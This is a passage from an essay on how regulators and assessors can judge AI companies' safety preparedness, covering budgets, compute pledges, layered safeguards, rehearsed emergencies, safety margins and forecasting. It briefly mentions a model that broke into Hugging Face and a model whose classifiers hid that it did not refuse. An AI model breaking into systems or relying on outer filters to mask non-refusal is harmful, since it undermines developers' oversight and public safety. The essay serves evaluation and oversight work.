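The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choices 60% of the time. Because the test used so few pairs, the margin of error was about ten percentage points, and the model may have done no better than chance. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026. Although these models were far better at programming, they had apparently not improved at matching the experts' choices. They scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

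People can also agree on a proposal and still be wrong, and nobody knows yet which proposals would have produced useful safeguards. A regulator should therefore be reluctant to reward a company just because its research sounds promising. It is much safer to reward results that an outsider can check.

### Spending and staff

A company's safety budget and headcount show whether it has the capacity to act, but they are easy to inflate. The company can move customer support or ordinary security staff into a "safety" department without doing any more safety work.

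A pledge of a fixed amount of computing power can also shrink as a share of a company's total. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on aligning superintelligence. If its total computing power grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be only 2% of the new total. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for the research in May 2024. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* that the team had never received close to the promised share.

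An assessor could ask for records showing what share of the company's current computing power its safety teams used. Staff could confirm whether managers had refused their requests.

### Finished safeguards

A finished safeguard is better evidence of readiness than a budget because inspectors can test it by attacking it. But a company that earns credit for each safeguard has a reason to build several easy ones and test them against attacks it already knows how to stop.

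A company with a hidden weakness can also pass an honest inspection. Anyone who had tested GPT-6.2 Astra only with all its safeguards on would have seen it block every request. SecureBio could switch the classifiers off, so it noticed that the model itself was not refusing. Inspectors should test each layer separately in this way, because a layer that does nothing today will offer no protection when attackers learn to get past the others.

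### Rehearsed emergencies

An exercise can show who notices an alarm at two in the morning, who has the authority to shut down a model, and whether that person answers the phone. A company with excellent technology can still do badly on all three.

From January to August 2019, shortly before COVID-19, US federal agencies and 12 states took part in such an exercise, Crimson Contagion, which simulated a flu pandemic that began in China. It revealed shortages of equipment and money and confusion about which agency was in charge, and all of these problems reappeared in 2020. The exercise was much better than the 2019 pandemic ratings at finding what was wrong, but the government did not fix most of it in time. An assessor should therefore give little credit for holding an exercise and much more for fixing the problems it reveals. A second exercise can check whether they have been fixed.

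Organisers can also rig an exercise. In 2002 the American military held Millennium Challenge, a war game that cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired general playing the enemy, sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid electronic surveillance and sank 16 American ships in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what Van Riper could do, and the American side won.

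An AI company that designs its own exercise could make it easy to pass by choosing a convenient date, warning its staff and telling the attackers which methods are off limits. To prevent this, an outside assessor could choose the date and scenario, then report how long the company took to notice the problem, decide what to do and contain the model. If a company cut its response time from six hours in spring to one hour in autumn, that improvement would be hard to fake.

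### Safety margins

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends safety margins wide enough to cover uncertainty about both the risk and the safeguards.

Suppose a company must have a safeguard ready when its models reach an 80-hour time horizon, and its best model measures 27 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the company appears to have 5.6 months. But if the measurement could be too low by a factor of two, the true horizon might be 54 hours, and a company that wants to be safe should plan for only two months.

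An assessor should look at the level at which a company promises to act and ignore how far that level lies below the company's official danger threshold. A wide margin between the two can show that the company takes its own uncertainty seriously, but the company can also create one by raising the threshold. If it moves the threshold from 80 hours to 160 and promises to act at 80, it gains a wide margin without acting any sooner.

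### Acting on forecasts or waiting for evidence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should rely much less on forecasts of advanced AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They want governments to collect better evidence and build general resilience, the ability to limit harm whatever its cause. This could include strengthening cyber defences and improving incident reporting.

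Their earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), gives a more specific reason. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of past ones, and an astronomer can use physics to predict an asteroid's path. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor a well-tested theory, so their estimates rest largely on intuition. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that drastic measures, such as restricting powerful AI to a few companies, would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

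The forecasting record and the poor agreement among safety experts give some support to those who favor general resilience over preparing for specific dangers. A company that prepares for the wrong danger wastes money and may become overconfident. General resilience avoids much of this because it doesn't require anyone to predict the right danger.

The main reply is that a company that waits until it observes the danger will be unprotected for as long as its safeguard takes to build. Mosca's inequality describes the same problem for encryption. Raman and colleagues favour "good, not perfect" thresholds for this reason, to prevent intolerable harm before it occurs. A company that refuses to forecast and prepares only for today's models is also, in effect, predicting that next year's will be similar, and that prediction has been wrong for several years running.

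When the danger comes from inside a developer, slow adoption also gives less protection than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. The model that broke into Hugging Face had no customers. Their argument is stronger for harms that depend on many organisations using AI, such as failures in hospitals or courts.

How accurate a forecast has to be depends on what the company would do with it. Suppose lacking a needed safeguard would cause $1 billion of harm. If the safeguard costs $20 million, it is worth building when the chance of needing it exceeds 2%. One expert might put that chance at 10% and another at 40%, but both would recommend building it. If the company instead had to delay a model at a cost of $250 million, the chance would have to exceed 25%, and the experts would disagree about what to do.

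So rough forecasts are good enough for cheap preparations, while expensive ones need better evidence. This rule works less well for catastrophes. If the possible harm is $1 trillion, the same $250 million delay is worthwhile at any probability above 0.025%. An expert who put the chance at 0.1% would favour the delay and one who put it at 0.01% would oppose it, but nobody can reliably tell which is right. Narayanan and Kapoor would say such numbers shouldn't decide policy, and their critics would answer that somebody still has to choose whether to delay.

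A company can make the choice easier by shortening its lead times. Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months to put in place, and designing it and finding suppliers take up 8 of those months but only a tenth of the cost. If the company does that work now, it can wait 8 months longer for evidence before committing the rest of the money.
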